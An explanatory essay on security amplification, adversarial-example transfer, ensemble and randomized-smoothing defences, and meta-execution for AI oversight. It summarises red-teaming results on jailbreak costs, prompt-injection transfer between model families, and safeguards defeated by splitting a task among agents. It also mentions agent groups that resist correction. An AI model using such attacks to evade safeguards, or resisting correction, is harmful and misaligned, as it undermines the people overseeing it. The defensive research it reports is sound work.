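The new version returned more than twice as many outputs from unsafe models, though those outputs made up a smaller share of its answers. An output's source is also only a rough guide to whether it is harmful, since an unsafe model can produce a harmless output.

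The better version depends on what happens after an abstention. A company that can send a disputed invoice to a clerk loses little when the algorithm abstains, but could lose a great deal by paying a fraudulent bill. A system that must respond immediately may have no such option. The paper also describes a compromise. After R failed tries, the algorithm tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or choose from the rejected outputs, which halves the added risk but leaves half of the abstentions.

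## Security amplification: making harmful inputs harder to find

Voting and consensus sampling help only if enough of the agents behave well on a given input. Security amplification addresses inputs on which nearly every copy of an agent fails. In Christiano's statement of the problem, developers use many calls to an agent A, along with any other tools, to build a significantly more secure system A⁺. An agent is more secure when it is harder to find an input on which it behaves badly. A⁺ might take a day to respond, compared with a second for A.

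"Significantly" means that each round should multiply the difficulty, not just add to it. Suppose a fraudster needs one day to find an invoice that fools the agent. Twenty rounds raise that to nearly 2,900 years if each round doubles the time, but only to three weeks if each round adds a day.

Security amplification requires a starting agent that is already fairly secure. Christiano expects amplification to be impossible if random inputs often make the agent fail. He thinks a person can be secure enough to start with, because we can arrange someone's work so that others can't reliably exploit them.

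### Why difficulty is a better measure than frequency

The share of bad inputs depends on where the inputs come from. Suppose an agent scores payment plans, and one plan in a million is terrible but gets an excellent score. If plans arrive at random, the flaw hardly matters. But if a program generates a million plans and submits the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the million include such a plan, and if so, the program will probably submit it. Christiano had this kind of unintended harm in mind as well as deliberate attacks, because AI systems often search for whatever earns an overseer's approval.

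*Control and security* records an October 2016 exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment. Christiano describes the goal as an agent that very probably behaves well on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. These inputs include the invoices that normally arrive, invoices written by a fraudster, and plans selected by a search program, unless producing them takes too much work.

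An agent may be hard to fool with a forged document but easy to fool with a clever argument, so no single number captures how difficult it is to find a harmful input. Christiano therefore requires only that this difficulty rise substantially under some reasonable definition.

### Inherited weaknesses and new ones

Trickery, threats or a faulty display can make a person's judgement fail. A model that learns to imitate the person will tend to fail on the same inputs. Security amplification is supposed to remove these inherited weaknesses. Developers would train a model on the person's judgements, amplify its security, train another model on the result, and repeat. The models need not become more capable. The method has to work even if the developers never find the weaknesses, because an attacker may be better at finding them.

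Security amplification does not remove weaknesses that come from training. For example, a model might learn to approve any invoice that contains a certain meaningless string of characters, which would never sway a person. It also cannot help if a model is unable to represent a secure way of behaving. Christiano leaves both problems to other methods. These problems matter for the whole scheme because every round ends with training, so a round can introduce new flaws while removing old ones.

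### The argument from simpler questions

In 2018 Christiano explained why he thought security amplification was probably possible. Suppose every question has some level of complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest question that corrupts a single agent, and let k₀ be the level at which questions become too simple to split any further. The argument has three premises:

1. A group of agents can split any question more complex than k₀ into strictly simpler ones.
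2. Questions of complexity k₀ or less are safe, so k_A is greater than k₀.
3. If every agent in the group behaves well, the group behaves well.

The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than the simplest attack on one agent. A question of complexity k_A might corrupt an agent that read it, but the group splits it into pieces that are all simpler than k_A and so are safe. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack. After enough rounds of grouping, any remaining attack would be too complex for anyone to find.

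The group must split a question without any agent reading all of it, because reading the whole question could corrupt that agent. Christiano does this with meta-execution, in which each agent sees only a small piece.

### Complexity as improbability

Christiano defines complexity by imagining that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He randomly chooses a strategy for doing so from all those that are not actively evil. He might type a random string, ask about something in his own life, or divide all possible questions into categories and toss coins to choose among them. Half the time, he picks a random question, imagines answering it, and returns one of the subquestions that come up.

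If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has about 10 bits of complexity, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20. A long but familiar question can therefore be simpler than a short string of gibberish. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws, so adding a fixed number of bits in every round multiplies the difficulty by a fixed factor, as the definition of security amplification requires.

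An attack can be easy to find even when each version of it is complex, because many versions may work. Suppose each version of a fraudulent invoice has a complexity of 60 bits, but 2⁴⁰ equally likely versions would fool the agent. Their combined probability is 2⁻²⁰, so random draws would find one after about a million attempts. Christiano also defines complexity for a whole distribution η of questions, as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any question Q. If η is uniform over the fraudulent versions, the formula gives 20 bits, which corresponds to the same million attempts.

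The largest value can also be misleading. Suppose η is almost identical to µ but has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a question whose probability under µ is 10⁻⁴⁰. The formula gives about 103 bits because of a question that will almost never appear. Christiano suggested that it may be better to use the smallest complexity of any distribution within a total variation distance ε of η, because this measure ignores such rare differences.

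### When a subquestion is simpler

Suppose answering any question involves N subquestions, and Q′ is one that could arise from several original questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The random process uses the subquestion strategy half the time. It then picks the original Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ) and selects Q′ from the N subquestions with probability 1/N. Adding up the possible originals gives

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

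The subquestion is therefore simpler than the actual original question, Q, if Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets, meaning that somebody who saw only the subquestion would have less than a 1/(2N) chance of guessing Q. If N is 16, the chance must be below 1/32, so each subquestion must discard more than 5 bits of information about the original.

| Equally likely originals | Information discarded | Complexity of the subquestion, if N = 16 |
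|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | At most 5 bits more than the original |
| 32 | 5 bits | No more than the original |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | At least 5 bits less |

When the company checks the bill for 120 chairs, one subquestion might be whether 120 is more than 100. Thousands of other questions could lead to this one, so it reveals almost nothing about the invoice. Another subquestion might be what a line of small print means. If that line appears on only one invoice, anyone who saw the subquestion could identify the original question, so the calculation does not guarantee that the subquestion is any simpler. The subquestion also contains the text that might corrupt the agent. The unusual material in an attack is the hardest part to simplify, and the group would have to split up the line to do it.

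Christiano notes that the bound is pessimistic, because the random process can reach Q′ in other ways, especially if Q′ is a common kind of question. But the first premise must hold for every question above k₀, and some sets of questions might violate it. If a few strange questions split only into one another, the simplest of them will never split into anything simpler. Christiano therefore thought a good definition would probably need a way of splitting in which any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of original questions. Mathematicians call a network with this property a small-set expander. Nobody has shown that a useful way of splitting ordinary questions has this property.

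### Are the simplest questions safe?

To estimate k_A, Christiano imagined testing a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about every danger anyone can think of. Ten people working full time, each at one random question every 30 seconds, could get through about two million a year, so 100 million (10⁸) would take them 50 years. Christiano expected that a little effort to choose promising questions would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often. At a factor of 100, ten people could do the equivalent of the full test in six months.

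He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would not include an attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he did not know where between these numbers attacks would start to appear. The two numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. If each round made the pieces 5 bits simpler, 15 rounds would move the group from the 27-bit level to the 100-bit level. With 16 subquestions per round, that would take about 10¹⁸ calls for each original question, so developers would need distillation to keep the amount of computation down.

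The estimates are intuitions about a careful person, and nobody has carried out the test. If 10⁸ random questions contained no attack, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than three in 10⁸ such questions are attacks, and therefore that no single attack has a complexity below about 25 bits.

Testing an AI model this way is easier than testing a person but still demanding. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling infeasible for failure probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It instead breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps towards it and multiplies their probabilities. An earlier study of small models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), drew more samples from the inputs most likely to cause the failure, then corrected for this bias, which worked better than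 random sampling. But it defined failure as the model producing a particular token, and testers have no such exact criterion for betrayal or bad judgement.

Running each question once could also miss attacks that work only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that even a few hundred samples per input are probably too few to show how often a model misbehaves. If an input produces no failures in 300 runs, the model could still fail on it 1% of the time. This problem is less serious for Christiano's scheme, which leaves low failure probabilities to reliability amplification.

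Dai raised a more basic objection in *Control and security*. Christiano had said he would be satisfied with a system that could withstand attackers no smarter than the best AI the available computing resources could produce. The only realistic way he saw to get there was adversarial training, in which testers search for attacks and the system learns from what they find. Dai answered that an AI within Christiano's limit, but with different abilities from the testers, may find kinds of weakness that they cannot. The people judging the results may also fail to recognise a disastrous answer.

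Splitting questions is a partial defence. If agents only receive questions from a list that testers have already tried, even a brilliant attacker can't show them anything new. The attacker can still influence which questions each agent receives and how the answers fit together, and the testers still have to recognise a bad answer.

### Well-behaved members in a badly behaved group

Christiano did not think the third premise was true in general. In his example, a group first asks what the user wants and then which action would best satisfy those wishes. Both questions sound harmless, but the group ends up pursuing its own description of the user's wishes, which may be wrong, instead of remaining open to correction. He thought the process's designers would need a better theory of corrigibility to avoid such mistakes. He also worried that ideas that spread easily within a group could start to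 pursue goals of their own, but hoped that amplifying the security and reliability of whole groups would prevent this.

Recent experience supports his doubts. In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concluded that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. In one of its examples, a hacking group got around safeguards by dividing a cyber campaign among several agents. *Architecture matters for multi-agent security* describes tests on six models. The same model could refuse a harmful task or carry it out depending only on how the researchers had organised the agents, and the safest arrangement in one setting was the riskiest in another.

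These cases mostly involve users with harmful aims, whereas Christiano wanted to protect users from corrupted agents. But they show a drawback of the first premise. A subquestion is simpler because it leaves out the original question, so the agent answering it can't tell what the answer is for. An agent asked to compare 120 with 100 can't know whether it is helping to stop a fraud or commit one, or whether another agent has split up the task badly.

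### Looking for a better definition

Christiano wrote that his definition of complexity could not be the right one, but he expected a better one was possible. One obvious problem is that µ leaves out evil strategies. A fraudster might think of the misleading small print in an afternoon, while a well-meaning person picking questions at random might almost never produce it. The attack would count as extremely complex even though the people most likely to use it would find it easily.

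The definition also ignores what attackers learn from failed attempts. Suppose a ten-letter password makes an agent approve anything. An attacker who learns only whether each guess worked faces about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. If the agent's replies reveal how many letters are correct so far, 260 guesses are enough. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested attacks on seven language models. The attacks needed about a thousand queries when the models revealed only their answers, about a hundred when they also revealed token probabilities, and a few dozen when they showed their full reasoning. For attacks that adapted to each reply, the number of queries was inversely proportional to the information each reply gave away, as the theory predicted. Attacks that ignored the replies needed far more queries. A search of 10⁸ random questions also ignores the replies, so it can greatly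 overestimate the difficulty for an attacker who can experiment.

The work factor, an older measure from computer security, is the amount of computation needed to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models by measuring the computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. The paper compares Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version given extra safety training. The table gives the results in trillions of operations.

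| Type of attack | Original model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internal calculations | Not reached in ten attempts | 189 |
| Another model rewrites the request | 31 | 45 |
| Ready-made templates | 21 | 25 |

The extra training made the hardest of the three attacks easier and the other two harder. Which version is more secure therefore depends on the attack, which supports Christiano's view that difficulty is not a single number. An attacker free to choose would use the easiest method, and by that standard the extra training increased the difficulty by only about 16%.

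Costs in money are easier to compare. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four leading models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the models cost less than $300 each to break. For the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal attack for less than an estimated $14,000. The $14,000 figure reflects only the attacks FAR.AI tried, so a better method could lower it.

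Computation and money are more realistic measures of an attacker's effort than µ, but they don't replace it in Christiano's argument. He built µ so that subquestions would come up often and therefore tend to count as simple. The computation or money needed to attack an agent has no similar link to how a group splits its questions. To use either measure, developers would have to build the group, attack it, and compare the amount needed with the amount needed to attack a single agent.

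## Why copies share weaknesses: attacks that transfer and defences by ensemble

Voting among copies of an agent removes random failures but does not protect against an input that reliably causes failure. Christiano gives the example of a clever argument that could persuade one copy of him to sabotage the group's work. Showing ten copies the same argument would persuade all ten.

As in Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote does worse with more voters when each voter is usually wrong. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of working on each copy, it has a 98.8% chance of working on a majority vote among 11 copies.

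Christiano's answer is to split up the input instead of copying the agent. A simpler defence is to have different models vote. Suppose each of three models fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent. Only about three inputs in a trillion would then fool a majority, so an attacker trying random inputs would need about 330,000 times as many attempts as against one model. If the models all fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help. Real attackers also don't search at random, and someone who knows which models are voting can look for an input that fools them all.

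### Adversarial examples

The earliest evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could always make a network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by changing the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples. The pattern of the change matters more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

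An attack transfers if it was found against one model and also works on another. To test whether attacks transfer, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. They then altered test pictures to fool a network trained on the first half, and showed the altered pictures to the other networks.

| Network tested | Error, unaltered pictures | Error, smallest changes | Error, enlarged changes | Error, random noise of the enlarged size |
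|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network under attack | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layout, same half of the data | 2.1% | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layout, other half of the data | 2.1% | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fooled the first network had only a modest effect on a second network trained on an entirely different set of pictures. Slightly larger changes in the same direction fooled the second network 43% of the time.

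Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much of this weakness two networks share. A picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and a small change to the picture is a step in some direction. For a pair of simple networks, they found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular directions in which a small step fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random steps within the space these directions span fooled the second network 89% of the time. A pair of convolutional networks, which suit images better, shared only about 2 of 15 directions, but such random steps still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

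Attacks transfer because the networks' boundaries between labels lie in nearly the same places. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from a typical picture to either one, so a step a little past the first boundary usually crosses the second as well. This also explains why enlarging the changes helped so much in the earlier experiment.

Attacks do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a version of the digits data on which attacks did not transfer between two kinds of model, even though both kinds were accurate and easy to attack directly.

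### Why separately trained networks have the same weaknesses

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile patterns from their data. To recognise a dog in a photo, a network trained only for accuracy will use features that people use, such as ears and a tail, but also faint patterns that predict the label well and that a tiny change to the photo can reverse.

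To test this, they made tiny changes to each training photo so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, and then relabelled the photo to match. A photo that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these photos and tested them on ordinary ones from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. A network trained normally scored 95.3%, and guessing would score 10%.

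With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3%. When every image in a class got the same wrong label (all dogs labelled as cats, for example), it scored 43.7%. The second result is stronger evidence, because every feature a person could see now pointed to the wrong label. The network must have learned to recognise ordinary photos from the tiny changes, so those changes contained patterns that really help to predict the label.

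Ilyas and colleagues also trained five types of network on the altered photos. Attacks designed for the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from these photos, as the theory predicts. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of adversarial example exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful features.

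If the explanation is right, training more models on similar data will not remove the weakness. Correlated mistakes limit majority votes in the same way even when no one is attacking, but an attacker can make them far more common by searching for inputs that cause them.

### Combining weak defences

Even if models share weaknesses, combining several imperfect defences might help, because each could stop attacks that the others miss. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew exactly how each one worked.

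Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the answers differ too much. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy in one test against attackers who did not know about the defence. Warren He and colleagues later got past it with every picture they tried. On handwritten digits, the changes had to be only 23% larger than those needed to defeat the colour reduction alone.

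They had the same success against a group of classifiers that each specialised in telling certain labels apart. The changes had to be 81% larger than for a single classifier, but were still small.

The third combination used three detectors from different research groups and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. On a standard measure of distortion, an attacker had to change a picture by 0.11 to fool the unprotected classifier and by 0.18 to fool the classifier and all three detectors. The larger change was still too small to see.

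He and colleagues suggest that transfer explains this result, because pictures designed to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time. But limited transfer is not enough for security, since an attacker who targeted all three detectors together could still succeed even where an attack on one rarely fooled another.

### A multi-scale ensemble and its re-evaluation

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives several versions of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise and other small random changes. Its layers, which process the picture in stages, then make separate predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car, earlier layers still mostly detect a dog.

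Their method ranks the layers' scores for each label and uses a score below the highest, so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the result. They compare this to an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Without any training on adversarial examples, they reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under a standard set of automated attacks. The CIFAR-10 result was close to the best known, and the CIFAR-100 result was better than the previous best.

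A few months later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) retested the method with the code its designers had released.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 89% | 64% |
| Standard automated attacks | 62% | 48% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | 11% | 14% |

The 62% is lower than the original 72% because Fort and Lakshminarayanan used larger models, trained them for longer, and did not release them. The fall from 62% to 11% is a fairer measure of how much the standard test missed.

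The ensemble had made adversarial examples harder for the usual search methods to find without making them rare. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by modifying the classifier so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original test found one only 60% of the time. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of security unless the search method can find weaknesses that are known to exist.

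The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted. Fort discovered the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

### Transfer between newer models

Retraining the same kind of network from a different random starting point gives little protection. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed (*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, 2025). Images altered to fool some of the classifiers fooled the others at similar or slightly lower rates.

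Attacks on the networks' internal activations rarely transferred. Two networks can give the same answers while representing pictures very differently inside, so a change that exploits one network's representation is meaningless in another's. But a fraudster who sends an invoice controls only the input, and attacks on inputs do transfer. Training three models separately might therefore guard against one training run that produces a hostile model, but not against an invoice that misleads all three.

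Language models from different families share fewer weaknesses, at least to attacks that a program has tuned to one model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The researchers tuned the instructions against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models. The table shows how often the attacks worked on some of these models.

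| Model | Tuned for one task | Tuned to work across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original target | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, but the difference between families is large. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 19 mostly older open models. Within a family, attacks transferred more often between models with more similar internal representations. Transfer sometimes also depended strongly on direction. Attacks on Mistral worked on a related model, NeuralChat, 72% of the time, but attacks on NeuralChat worked on Mistral only 25% of the time.

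Public competitions suggest that models from different companies share more weaknesses than this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that many successful attacks from one such contest also worked on other leading models, and treats this as a sign of shared vulnerabilities and a risk of correlated failures. People may be more likely than a tuning program to find tricks that work on many models. However, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on another competition, warns that entrants could adapt a successful strategy from one model to the next, which may inflate measured transfer.

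A company that wants several models to check its invoices should therefore prefer models from different families. But a transfer rate of 2% measures how often an attack designed against one model also works on another, not how hard it is to fool a mixed panel with an attack designed against all its members.

### Adding randomness to the input

Combining calls does provide security when each call receives a different, randomly altered version of the input. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the same classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses this method.

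Suppose there are two possible labels, and the classifier says "dog" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote still returns "dog" after any change to the picture shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p).

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. With more than two labels, the formula gives a lower limit on the radius.

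The proof looks for the worst possible classifier that says "dog" on a share p of the noisy copies. For an attacker who moves the picture in a certain direction, the worst case is a flat boundary straight ahead, with every "not dog" answer beyond it. Noise in that direction has standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the share of "dog" answers falls to

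Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is above one half when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 1 could reduce the share of "dog" answers from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. A change would need a length of at least 1.16 to reduce the share to 50%.

All the votes come from one classifier, which may be easy to fool on its own. The method works because the attacker chooses the picture but not the noise. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a total length of about 194, more than 160 times the guaranteed radius. Each run therefore adds a different random pattern, much larger than the one the attacker designed. Ordinary voting among copies lacks this protection because the randomness is inside the agent and every copy reads the same input.

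The multi-scale ensemble also added noise, but it used a single pass through the network and had no proof. Smoothing needs many runs because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99%. Doubling the radius with the same amount of noise would require a p of about 99.9998%, and establishing that with the same confidence would take about 4.2 million unanimous runs.

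More noise also increases the radius, but it hides details that the classifier needs. The table gives results for ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The middle column shows the share of photos whose label is both correct and guaranteed within the radius.

| Radius | Correct and guaranteed | Correct on unaltered photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
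| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes the picture substantially. A change of length 1 could turn one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or change 1,000 values by about 3% of that range each. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius if they know only how often the classifier returns each label.

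Text is harder to protect this way. A line of misleading small print changes an invoice too much for slight noise to hide it, and noise strong enough to hide the line would probably also hide the total. Random rewording would be a closer equivalent for text, but the reworded line would still be misleading.

*ATHENA* (2020) describes an ensemble that relies on deliberate variety instead of noise. Each member is trained on pictures transformed in a different way, and every new picture goes through the same transformation before reaching that member. The ensemble then combines the members' answers, for example by majority vote. *ATHENA* reports that two or three transformations were too few to stop every kind of attack, so the ensemble uses many. Like smoothing, this changes each member's input. But an attacker can learn fixed transformations in advance, as He and colleagues did when they defeated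 feature squeezing, so variety alone does not provide smoothing's guarantee.

### Longer reasoning

A defender can also spend more computation on a suspicious input by letting one model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. In one test, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to find a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions.

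On tasks with clear rules like these, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks or told them what to expect.

The researchers also asked 40 people to try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. The testers did not know which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels.

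| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attacking the highest level took about twice as many attempts as attacking the lowest. This improvement is modest by Christiano's standard, since he wants the difficulty to multiply in every round. Nearly a fifth of the attacks found at lower levels still worked at the highest.

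Longer reasoning made little difference when the rules were unclear. Attackers could reword a request for information that had both harmless and harmful uses until answering no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues see this as a problem with the rules and the grading more than with the model's resistance to attack. In some other tests, a little extra reasoning initially helped the attacker, because the model needed it to work out what the attacker wanted. Some inputs also made the model reason less, which made it easier to fool, but a monitor could detect unusually short reasoning.

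*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models can also benefit from longer reasoning, but only if the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps models that are already robust more than those that are easy to fool. Christiano similarly expects security amplification to work only if the starting agent is already fairly secure.

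## Meta-execution: processing an input that no single copy sees whole

With both voting and longer reasoning, the agent still reads an entire suspicious input. Christiano's argument about simpler questions depends on meta-execution, which instead shows each copy of the agent only a small piece of the input.

### Messages, pointers and agents

The basic object is a message, which contains text and pointers. A pointer refers to another message or to an agent without showing it. An agent that receives the message "Which is larger, [a] or [b]?" can read those words but doesn't know what [a] and [b] are unless it looks. The pointer [a] might refer to a number, or to a thousand-page contract that consists of many messages with pointers of their own.

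An agent can do four things:

- look at the message behind a pointer
- create a new agent, which has not yet seen anything
- send a message to an agent and read the reply
- reply to whoever asked it a question, which ends its work

In *alba*, Christiano's published code for the ALBA scheme, a person can play the agent by typing these operations as commands. The command "ask" creates a new agent and sends it a question in one step.

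Nothing in the system changes once it has been created. If agent A answers a question, the system keeps A as it was and creates a new agent, A′, that remembers the exchange. A follow-up question should go to A′, because A has no memory of the first one. Software can save and copy an AI agent this way, but it can't copy a person. For experiments with people, Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* suggests having a different person take over at each step and rely on the written record. Ought is a research organisation that studied how to divide difficult thinking into small tasks.

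Christiano chose this rule to keep each agent's job simple. If agents could alter messages, each would have to know who else was using a message and what changes they expected. Because they can't, an agent only has to work out the most helpful reply. The rule also stops a copy that has gone wrong from rewriting messages that other copies already hold.

### Finding the largest of three numbers

Suppose an invoice has three charges, 40, 120 and 75, and the company wants to know which is largest. The first copy receives the question "What is the largest number in [a]?" The table lists the steps in order, and each pointer keeps the same letter throughout.

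| Copy | What it looks at or learns | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [a]: "the list with first element [b] and remaining elements [c]" | Asks copy 2 for the largest number in [c] |
| 2 | [c]: "the list with first element [d] and remaining elements [e]" | Asks copy 3 for the largest number in [e] |
| 3 | [e]: "the list whose only element is [f]" | Replies "[f]" |
| 2 | Copy 3's reply | Asks copy 4 whether [d] or [f] is larger |
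| 4 | [d] and [f]: 120 and 75 | Replies "[d]" |
| 2 | Copy 4's reply | Replies "[d]" |
| 1 | Copy 2's reply | Asks copy 5 whether [b] or [d] is larger |
| 5 | [b] and [d]: 40 and 120 | Replies "[d]" |
| 1 | Copy 5's reply | Replies "[d]" |

Copies 1, 2 and 3 never see a number, and copies 4 and 5 see only two each. The answer is a pointer to 120, so even the copy that gives the final answer doesn't see that number.

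A budget stops the work from going on forever. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation, and an agent that asks a question must also give part of its budget to the agent that answers, which can return whatever it doesn't use. This example takes 11 operations. The same method would take about 5 million for a list of a million numbers, well within the budget of a billion that Christiano mentions as an example.

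An agent with no budget left must reply immediately. If copy 1 had given copy 2 only three operations, copy 2 would have used one to look at [c] and one to question copy 3, and copy 3's work would have used the last. Copy 2 could then only report that it needed more operations to compare [d] with [f].

### Hiding the question too

In this example, copy 1 could read the question. But a question that might corrupt an agent has to go behind a pointer too, so meta-execution starts with a message such as "What should an agent in state [s] do after receiving input [i]?" The state is what the agent remembers from earlier, and the input is what the user or an attacker has sent.

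The copies then have to work out what the input means. As Ought explains, one copy might find that [i] is a question made up of a first word and remaining words, which it sees only as pointers. Another copy might find that the first word starts with a certain letter, and a third might look at that letter and see an "R".

The numbers could also be hidden behind pointers. If copy 4 received pointers to 120 and 75 as lists of digits, it could ask how long each list was. Learning that one had three digits and the other two would be enough to tell which whole number was larger, without looking at any digit.

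If a copy decides what to do without reading the text behind a pointer, its decision doesn't depend on that text, so an attacker who controls only the text can't influence the decision. The system can also store the decision and reuse it for other inputs. But some copies must eventually read the text, and it can influence the other copies through their replies.

The final reply is also a message with pointers, and an ordinary computer program has to turn it into an action. The program first asks what text the system should output, then what state the agent should end up in. It can store the state as it is, but it has to extract the text through simpler questions. It asks for the first character and the remaining text, then for the character's number in a standard code. To find that number, it can ask whether it is zero and whether it is even or odd, then repeat these questions for half the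 number. This reduces the extraction to yes-or-no questions, and if a reply is neither, the program asks again.

### A phrase that makes the agent fail

Christiano's first test case is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so developers can't filter the phrase out.

Suppose an attacker sends the sentence "Bob is not playing solitaire". The first copy sees only that the input is a string of characters behind a pointer. Other copies group the characters into words, and each word is assigned to a copy that reads it and can answer questions about it. Further copies use the answers to describe the sentence's meaning as "the claim that [p] has property [q]", where [q] points to "not having property [r]" and [r] points to "currently doing [t]". The copies together understand the sentence without any one of them reading all of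 it.

In a harder version, the agent fails if it thinks of the phrase. A copy that reads the sentence letter by letter might reach "not playing so" and fail by guessing the rest. It has much less reason to think of solitaire if it sees only "not having property [r]".

The phrase can still reappear in the copies' own messages. One copy might summarise the sentence for another and happen to write "not playing solitaire". The text a copy reads therefore depends on both the input and other copies' choices. The attacker controls only the input, so they have to find one that leads the copies to write the phrase themselves.

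Christiano suggests making this harder by having the copies behave partly at random, for example by varying their wording. As in randomized smoothing, the attacker controls the input but not the randomness. An input that would have made a single agent fail every time might then make the group fail only occasionally, and voting among separate runs can reduce occasional failures.

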